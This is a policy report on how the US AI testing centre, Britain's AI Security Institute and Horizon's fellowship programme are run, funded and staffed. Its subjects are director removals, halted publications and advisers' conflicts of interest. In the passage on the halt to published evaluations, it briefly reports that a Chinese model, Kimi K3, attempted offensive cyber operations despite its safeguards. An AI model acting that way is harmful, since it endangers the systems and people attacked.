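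Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST only three weeks earlier and kept that job. Commerce expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but by 8 November it had not filled the post.

### The halt to published evaluations

On 2 June, while Fall was still in charge, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directed the Treasury secretary, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, pointed out in a letter to two White House officials that the NSA's director would decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers.

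A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models internally. Asked about the change, a White House spokeswoman said numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

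There is a real case for some secrecy. The directive reportedly came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed account of how a model does so could itself be dangerous. But testers can withhold those details and still publish the overall result and enough of the method for others to judge it. A complete halt also hides findings that carry no such risk, including any that would embarrass a company or the administration.

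On 26 June, Budd asked that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre had usefully warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removals of Burns and Fall, the block on assessment reports, and the deletion of documents about testing agreements from the centre's website. According to Transformer, the agreements were with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and the documents were deleted in May. Khanna also objected that the centre no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, a task Trump's own AI Action Plan had given it. Lawmakers of both parties thus wanted the centre to publish more, partly because they saw this as useful against China.

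Despite the halt, the centre and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. They reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This one case does not show that officials routinely allow reports on Chinese models and hold back those on American ones. If they did, the public would get a distorted picture of where the dangers lie, even if every published result were accurate.

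### Ten million dollars and no law of its own

The centre receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Either way, the British institute has several times as much. Transformer's sympathy for the centre is unsurprising, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the AI safety field.

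The centre also lacks authority, which more money would not fix. No statute sets out its responsibilities, and neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to act on its findings. During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, the centre tested them and Fall received a briefing on the models' capabilities, but Transformer concluded that this work had little influence on the outcome. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to restore access. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and named Commerce, but not the centre, as a participant.

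Some members of Congress want to give the centre a legal basis. A June bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish it within NIST and would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Transformer reports that the bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most allowed under a ceiling set by House appropriators, and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. Writing the centre into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish it or let its work lapse, but would not necessarily protect a director from what happened to Burns unless Congress also limited the grounds for dismissal.

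### Reporting to the White House

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order defines its term as the technologies federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The new name therefore did not change what the centre tests.

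A change in who directs the staff would matter much more. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the report, a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his job, so the White House may have gained a role in running the centre at about the time it rejected Commerce's choice of director.

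The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The informal reporting may be the arrangement The Information described or a looser one alongside it.

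Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others say that closeness to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money.

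The reply has some force, because the centre's independence had not given it much influence. Officials at the White House and the Treasury made the important decisions in June, and a tester with access to them might have been heard earlier. Such access is less certain to bring the centre more money, since Congress decides its regular budget. The critics' worry would apply even if nobody falsified a result, because officials could delay a test, narrow its scope or leave the result unpublished, and an informal reporting line would leave little record of who had asked for this. If the White House wants quicker advice, a formal reporting line with a duty to publish could provide it and would answer much of the criticism.

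### The people chosen for wider AI roles

The White House relied on political officials and existing office-holders for government-wide AI policy. Sacks left his advisory post earlier in the year and joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Sacks's policies inside the White House, including the push to override state AI laws.

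In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days, probably until early February 2027, to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report security breaches. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the members include Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. Trump has separately commissioned a report on AI risks from the science council on which Sacks sits.

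None of the named members is known as an AI safety researcher. That is not a fault in itself, because the group has to weigh security, commerce and law as well as technical risk, and senior officials can commit their agencies to a plan, which a researcher cannot do. But the members will need someone to tell them whether a company's claims about its models are true. The centre was set up to check such claims, and its staff can do this well only if they are free to report unwelcome results.

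### Authority, interests and control

The Commerce Department gave Burns his authority, and the White House reportedly withdrew it. Both answer to the president, so there is little doubt that the president had the power to choose someone else, but the department's only public explanation was that it wanted a different direction.

The government would have paid Burns as director. Ethics officials would have had to examine any shares he held in Anthropic and any wish to work there again, but nothing public shows that they had finished before he left.

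The administration ended Burns's appointment within days. The public learned of his removal, and later of the centre's new reporting line, largely from unnamed sources. Members of Congress can demand explanations, but a minority member such as Khanna cannot on his own compel the department to answer.

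## Britain's AI taskforce and institute

In 2023 Britain brought a team of AI safety researchers into government as the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by a technology investor and advised by a board of outside experts. Within months the taskforce became a permanent institute, which has had far more money than the US testing centre. Several of its founders and advisers had invested in AI companies or worked for them, and the government took more than a year to publish what it knew about those interests. The institute relies on developers to share their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model.

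### The Frontier AI Taskforce

The government committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce in April 2023 and named Ian Hogarth as its chair that June. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, owned shares in several AI companies, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race towards "God-like" AI. According to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, and his taskforce would have "the same agility and delegated authority" as the COVID-19 vaccine taskforce.

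Ministers appointed Hogarth without an open competition. DSIT (2024), the science department that housed the taskforce, says ministers usually do this for short-term advisory roles, but Hogarth chaired a body with £100 million to spend, and his listed terms ran until December 2025.

The best argument for skipping a competition was speed, because Britain was to host a summit on AI safety in November 2023. When the government's AI investment fund hired a managing partner in 2026, choosing among more than 60 candidates took three months, according to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). If a search that long had started in June 2023, the new chair would have had about seven weeks before the summit. But the government had committed the money in April and could have started looking then.

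Hogarth publicly asked AI specialists and safety researchers anywhere in the world to get in touch. Someone unconnected to the taskforce copied the appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. Anyone could respond, but people already worried about catastrophic risks from AI were probably more likely than most to see it.

When Hogarth arrived, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join and had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the research team had over 50 years of collective experience, according to the first progress report by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the figure at 150 years. The figure adds up everyone's years in the field, so five people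 with ten years each count as much as 25 people with two. It shows how quickly the department gained expertise, but not how much the recruits' views differed.

The recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, who became research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger, who led an alignment research group at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme. By the second report, the taskforce had also enlisted 11 outside organisations, including Paul Christiano's testing project, ARC Evals, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit whose two founders came on loan to develop tests of AI's social effects.

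The advisory board began with seven members. Two of them, Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, were AI researchers. Bengio had won the Turing Award and later led an international scientific report on AI safety. Three were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to prepare the summit for Sunak and served as the board's vice-chair. No member came from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. The Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce that week to press for laws protecting workers, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*.

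### Hogarth's shares in AI companies

Hogarth held investments in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera, four companies whose work fell directly within the taskforce's remit. In June 2023 the government announced only that he had agreed to measures such as selling personal holdings, which would take effect from the start of his role. That September the chair of a House of Lords committee, Baroness Stowell, asked for details.

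Munby (2023), the department's most senior civil servant, replied on 19 October. She had examined his direct and indirect holdings and signed a joint statement with him that set out the measures, but she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. She wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, so some were apparently unfinished four months into his job.

DSIT first published Ian Hogarth's interests in October 2024, sixteen months after he started. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, an AI company outside the remit. The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, so he could not profit from any later rise, including one caused by the taskforce's work. He also arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI.

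Hogarth stayed at Plural but agreed to keep out of its decisions on companies directly within the institute's remit. He also agreed to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with outside interests. These terms were strict about money, but outsiders could not check them for sixteen months. A UK Parliament transcript shows that Hogarth gave evidence to a parliamentary committee beside Stability AI's head of public policy while he chaired the taskforce. At the time, the government had not yet published his stake in that company.

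### The Byline Times criticism

The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, investigated the taskforce's other members in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), and Byline Times presented the findings to a wider audience in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The Citizens argued that the members were too close to big technology companies and to effective altruism, and that these companies gain when governments worry about a distant apocalypse instead of the harm the companies already do.

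Some of the interests it documented relate directly to the taskforce's work. Christiano sat on the advisory board while the taskforce was partnering with ARC Evals, part of the organisation he had co-founded. ARC stood to gain influence and prestige from the partnership, whether or not it was paid. The founders of DeepMind, whose models the taskforce wanted to examine, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded.

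Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy and two smaller funds. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money. Grants of that size usually pay for a research group's students and computing, and neither article shows how much, if any, he received as income. The grants still give him a reason to stay on good terms with the funders.

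Other links are much weaker. Bengio had co-founded a company that the software firm ServiceNow bought. ServiceNow has worked for British government departments, and one of its partners had a contract with the Crown Prosecution Service. None of this connects Bengio's advice on AI safety to a benefit for anyone. Clifford's tie to DeepMind's founders is a documented interest, but The Citizens then described a dispute over DeepMind's use of health data in which Clifford had no reported part. It also noted that Christiano was living with the head of Open Philanthropy in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationship itself, and the grant came six years before the British appointment.

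The Citizens did not identify any taskforce decision made to benefit a company or funder. Funding also does not show that someone's views are insincere, since a funder worried about AI risk will naturally choose researchers who already share the worry. But a government that recruits from among that funder's grantees may hear the same priorities from each of them. The Citizens was right to ask why the taskforce had not chosen more people with a different outlook. The Collective Intelligence Project's work on social effects only partly answered that question.

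The department did not respond to Byline Times. Its position in the first progress report was that every appointment would follow its normal conflict-of-interest policy, and Munby had outlined how it applied this policy to Hogarth. Neither document gave details of the interests of Bengio, Christiano or Krueger. Byline Times mentioned Hogarth only briefly, although his shares in companies within the taskforce's remit were a more direct financial conflict than anything it reported about the other members.

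### A permanent institute

In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The institute tests advanced models, does foundational research on AI safety and helps others exchange information, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

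Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute published his explanation of why he had joined and why he thought other technical people should too. In 2018 he had written a paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei on training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge. Irving went on to lead research at the British testing body, Christiano led safety work at the American one, and Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic, whose models both bodies have tested.

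The institute has no regulatory powers, so its influence depends on developers and ministers finding its work useful. The initial £100 million helped it compete for researchers. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, covered results from two years of testing on over 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

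The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that models' success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. The report combined results from many models, so readers could follow the general trend but could not easily compare different companies' safeguards.

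Civil service rules give the institute a different kind of legitimacy by making it accountable. From the start, the department's permanent secretary answered for the taskforce's spending, which was subject to Treasury controls, and ministers answered to Parliament for its work. Staff who leave must follow the usual rules on taking outside jobs. A member of Parliament (MP) can therefore know who has to explain a bad test, although these rules don't make the tests accurate.

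Access to models is less secure. In 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised to let the taskforce examine their models, but the promise was voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic's refusal to submit its latest model caused fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced AI. Because the institute needs companies' consent for future tests, it has a reason not to embarrass them with its findings. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding for this reason, but a legal duty to submit models would remove the incentive.

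In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT and merged most of it into the business department, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. He moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. It now sits beside a new AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 one. The government set up the new taskforce to spread AI through public services and the economy. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, chairs the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Its most senior official is Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

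The move brought the testers closer to the head of government, as the recent changes at the US centre did. Burnham's government announced the move and named the ministers responsible, whereas the American staff report to the White House informally. But the institute now shares an office with people whose job is to promote the technology it tests, and they may not welcome a result that slows them down.

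### Jade Leung's route to Downing Street

Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before she joined the institute. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she left OpenAI in 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer. The institute didn't announce that appointment until May 2024, so she may have started in another role.

In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Leung his AI adviser. She reported to him and to the technology secretary, and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute, the government's testing body, which she was also helping to lead. She understood the tests and their limits, which few political advisers would. But because she had helped to build the institute, she was not the ideal person to tell Starmer if its methods were flawed.

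Her work as adviser went well beyond safety. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later credited her with securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. Starmer could give her whatever tasks he liked, but her expertise in AI safety gave her less authority on some of them, since a background in AI governance does not obviously qualify someone to advise on industrial policy.

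Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. In the announcement, the Cabinet Office did not say whether the British posts were paid or how the government would handle any overlap with the fellowship. Burnham had not yet chosen a new adviser.

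### Matt Clifford's investments

Clifford, Leung's predecessor as adviser, attracted much more criticism because he was still an active investor. Entrepreneur First, which he co-founded, helps people start technology companies and takes stakes in them. He led the government's review of AI policy from July to September 2024. In January 2025 Starmer accepted all 50 recommendations in the resulting plan and appointed him adviser on AI opportunities. Clark (2025), a minister, confirmed in the written parliamentary answer *Matt Clifford* that the appointment was direct and unpaid, and stated that Clifford's interests were on the government's website.

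That month Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that the public list left out Clifford's place on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no meetings and that he had given no advice on any AI company. He stepped down as the journalists began asking questions. The journalists understood that he had told DSIT about the role but that the department had not published it. If so, the omission was the department's fault, and the headline wrongly attributed it to Clifford.

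A freedom of information request later produced the rest of the list. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that Entrepreneur First had stakes in 449 technology companies, and that DSIT had kept these stakes off the public register, reportedly because the details were commercially sensitive. DSIT first published any of his interests on 10 October 2024, five weeks after his review had ended.

Clifford also kept most of his holdings, whereas Hogarth had to sell his most relevant ones. Under the terms in DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, he could not make new investments in AI or change the size of existing ones without permission. He had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions and all public purchasing decisions. Faculty was the only company whose shares he had to try to sell, at no more than their price when he signed the agreement.

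These terms stopped him from trading on confidential information or steering a contract to one of his companies, but not from gaining if his advice raised the value of AI companies in general. His many holdings gave him little reason to favour one start-up over another, but a strong reason to favour policies that suit them all. For example, Clifford argued that AI companies should be free to train their systems on copyrighted work. Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?* describes how critics in the creative industries pointed to his investments. He may well have believed that this policy was best for the country, and somebody who has helped start hundreds of companies does know what they need. Ministers could have kept that knowledge and reduced the conflict of interest by having people with no such investments review his plan before they accepted all of it.

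### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford left the adviser post in July 2025 but continued to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 it became public that Anthropic had appointed him to manage its international affairs. He planned to keep the ARIA post. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later said that officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to receive ARIA's information in a way that gave it an advantage.

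Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford decided to resign two days later. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but he presented the resignation as his own choice. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) observed that the facts fit both versions. Onwurah thought he had made the right decision but that important questions remained, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026).

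Clifford's interests were the same in September as when officials approved the arrangement in August, but MPs now knew about it. The officials may have been right that recusal would protect individual decisions, but much of ARIA's research involves AI, and a chair who must often recuse himself cannot lead the agency properly. McDonald let him stay until 6 November under tighter rules, which barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required the agency to report every fortnight. McDonald did not answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal.

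### The College of Experts

DSIT tried a more open way of getting outside advice in June 2026, when it launched its College of Experts. It chose 71 members through a competition that attracted 1,200 expressions of interest, according to the University of Cambridge. The members come from universities, research institutes and industry, and their subjects include AI, quantum technology, life sciences and cybersecurity. They volunteer up to five days a year for workshops, peer review and short conversations with officials.

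A competition of this size makes it harder to claim that ministers picked their friends, and the range of subjects makes it less likely that one funder or school of thought will dominate. But even if every member served the full five days, the college would supply only 355 days of work a year, less than two full-time employees would. It could review a plan such as Clifford's or criticise the design of a safety test, but it could not replace a team that examines new models for weeks at a time. Its members keep their outside jobs, so the department still has to ask about their interests. Burnham dissolved DSIT a month after the launch, which left the college without its original sponsor.

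### Authority, interests and control

Ministers authorised the taskforce, appointed Hogarth and Clifford directly, and answered to Parliament for the taskforce and the appointments. Leung's authority as adviser came from the prime minister. The department authorised the College of Experts to advise but not to make decisions.

The government pays the institute's staff, but several senior figures kept outside positions: Hogarth at Plural, Gal at Oxford and Clifford at Entrepreneur First. Hogarth gave up the chance to profit from the companies closest to his work, but Clifford mostly did not.

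Parliament and journalists could contest these appointments, but usually only after the expert had been in the post for months. Prime ministers can replace their advisers at will. Developers also have some control over the institute, since any of them can withhold a model from it.

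## Fellows placed by nonprofits in Washington and Sacramento

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit launched in 2022, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. The host office directs each fellow's work, but Horizon selects and pays the fellows. Much of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, the main financiers of Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics say this arrangement steers Congress towards its funders' concerns and may benefit companies linked to them. In June 2026 two AI advisers employed by a nonprofit began work in California's state government on similar terms.

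### How a Horizon fellowship works

According to Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and complete a short paid work test. They should know a technology well but need no policy experience. Each applies for a place in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank. Junior fellows, who typically have under three years' work experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks.

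The Horizon Institute for Public Service received well over 1,000 applications in its latest round, according to *Program Director (Talent)*, its job advertisement from early 2026, and it planned to place 35 fellows that year. It finds candidates partly by asking hundreds of organisations and individuals for names, so its choice of contacts affects who applies.

Training runs from January to March. Fellows study part-time and online while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of policy specialists.

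In April and May, the fellows look for offices to host them. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Each office then decides whether to make an offer. Most fellows receive several offers, and almost all find a placement.

Placements usually start in the summer and last six months for junior fellows and a year for the rest, with a possible second term. Horizon pays the salary and benefits, while the host supervises and directs all the work. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon also checks in with fellows occasionally and helps them find permanent jobs afterwards. Fellows therefore answer to the host for their work but depend on Horizon for pay and perhaps for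 help finding their next job.

Base salaries for the 2027 cohort are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new level for people with 12 or more years' experience. Everyone also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 towards moving costs.

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Most fellows then earned $105,000. The figure for the 2026 cohort was $113,000, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website. Higher pay opens the programme to people who could not otherwise afford to leave industry, but it makes the later drop to a public salary larger.

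### How many fellows stay in policy

More than 80 fellows had received full-time placements by January 2026, according to another job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The advertisement also says the fellowship has helped over 100 experts into policy roles, a number that presumably includes some of the 35 people then in training.

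Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Earlier, when Horizon had placed about 50 people, Founders Pledge reported that 100% of former fellows were still in policy or public service. A small fall is unsurprising as a programme grows. But "policy" includes jobs at think tanks, so neither figure shows how many specialists the government gained.

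TechCongress, an older nonprofit that has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, says two-thirds of its fellows move into public service or nonprofit work, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Horizon's figure is higher, perhaps partly because it selects people who already want a career in policy.

Critics see high retention as a way for a funder's influence to outlast the fellowship, and it does give Horizon's choice of people lasting effects. But once an office hires a former fellow, the office pays the salary, so the fellow no longer depends on Horizon's donors for income.

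### Politico's investigation in 2023

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley were then proposing to require licences for companies working on advanced AI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

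Open Philanthropy started the fellowship before Horizon existed as a legal entity, and in 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said Horizon's founders began as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since. Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

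Tax filings have since revealed some of Horizon's funding sources. Grantable, a database of such filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, a foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this in 2023. That and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund make up about 40% of the total. About 59% came through charities that manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants. The filings list the charities but not the donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether some of this money also came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

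Horizon has other donors, but some are very small by comparison. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Maurice Amado Foundation as a Horizon supporter, and Grantable lists $25,000 from it over two years. Horizon's fundraising policy is to refuse donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. That guards against explicit demands, but a donor who is happy with the kind of people Horizon selects doesn't need to make any.

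Critics cited by Politico feared that Open Philanthropy was moving attention from present harms to distant ones. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress might get only "one shot" at AI before losing interest.

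His argument holds only if congressional attention to AI is scarce and fellows changed how Congress used it. The first premise is plausible, though one measure can sometimes serve both concerns. A requirement to test models before release, for example, could cover both discrimination and models' ability to help with weapons. Politico had good evidence that fellows were in a position to affect the agenda, but almost none that they had done so. According to an Open Philanthropy web page, fellows would draft legislation and educate members of Congress, and photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But the heads of AI companies attended the same forum, and leading figures at several companies had signed a public warning about extinction that May, so Congress would have heard about catastrophic risk without the fellows.

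Some fellows also worked on other issues. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. Young's office said its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was focused on a biotechnology commission. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows worked on issues including auditing AI tools for equity, which is close to the work Raji wanted more of.

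The other offices mostly stressed who was in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided his own policy and that senior staff always supervised the fellow. The House Science Committee gave a similar answer about its policy staff. Blumenthal's office said he made independent decisions but would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing. Rounds's office did not respond. These answers establish that the fellows had no formal power, but they are less reassuring about informal influence if an office cannot check its fellow's technical advice.

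### Whether Horizon selects for beliefs

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Politico they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The passage about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's web page about the fellowship in 2023.

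The two accounts are hard to reconcile for the first cohort. A sceptic could have applied, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risk without believing that disaster is likely. But the wording would have put some sceptics off, and selecting for interest in catastrophic risk tends to favour people who worry about it. For later cohorts, the more likely source of bias is recruitment through sympathetic networks, which can produce a similar group without anyone asking about beliefs. Publishing the results of an anonymous survey of each cohort's views would be a cheap way to check.

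### The Washington Examiner on export controls

In November 2025, the conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on a different policy, export controls, which limit sales of advanced computer chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. Horizon wrote in its profiles that one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". Another had studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to continue working in government.

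The Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's business in China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

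The sequence of events is weak evidence of influence. Many national security hawks with no connection to effective altruism want to keep advanced chips from China, so Banks could easily have wanted the bill anyway. He might have chosen a fellow because he was already planning such work. The Foreign Affairs profile describes a fellow's part in export control work more directly, but it doesn't show whether the fellow changed the committee's position.

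Horizon replied that it took no policy positions, that its fellows and donors spanned the ideological spectrum, and that hosts alone decided what the fellows worked on. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so simple partisanship is an unlikely explanation. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls and effective altruism, and some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. But support from both parties does not rule out a shared outlook on AI risk, because that issue cuts across party lines.

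### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He told Politico in 2023 that he had done so to promote safety and that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

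Since the transfer, Moskovitz no longer stands to profit personally. The charity still has a financial interest in Anthropic while it keeps the shares, because it will have more to give away if the company prospers. Selling the shares and spreading the money across unrelated investments would remove that interest too.

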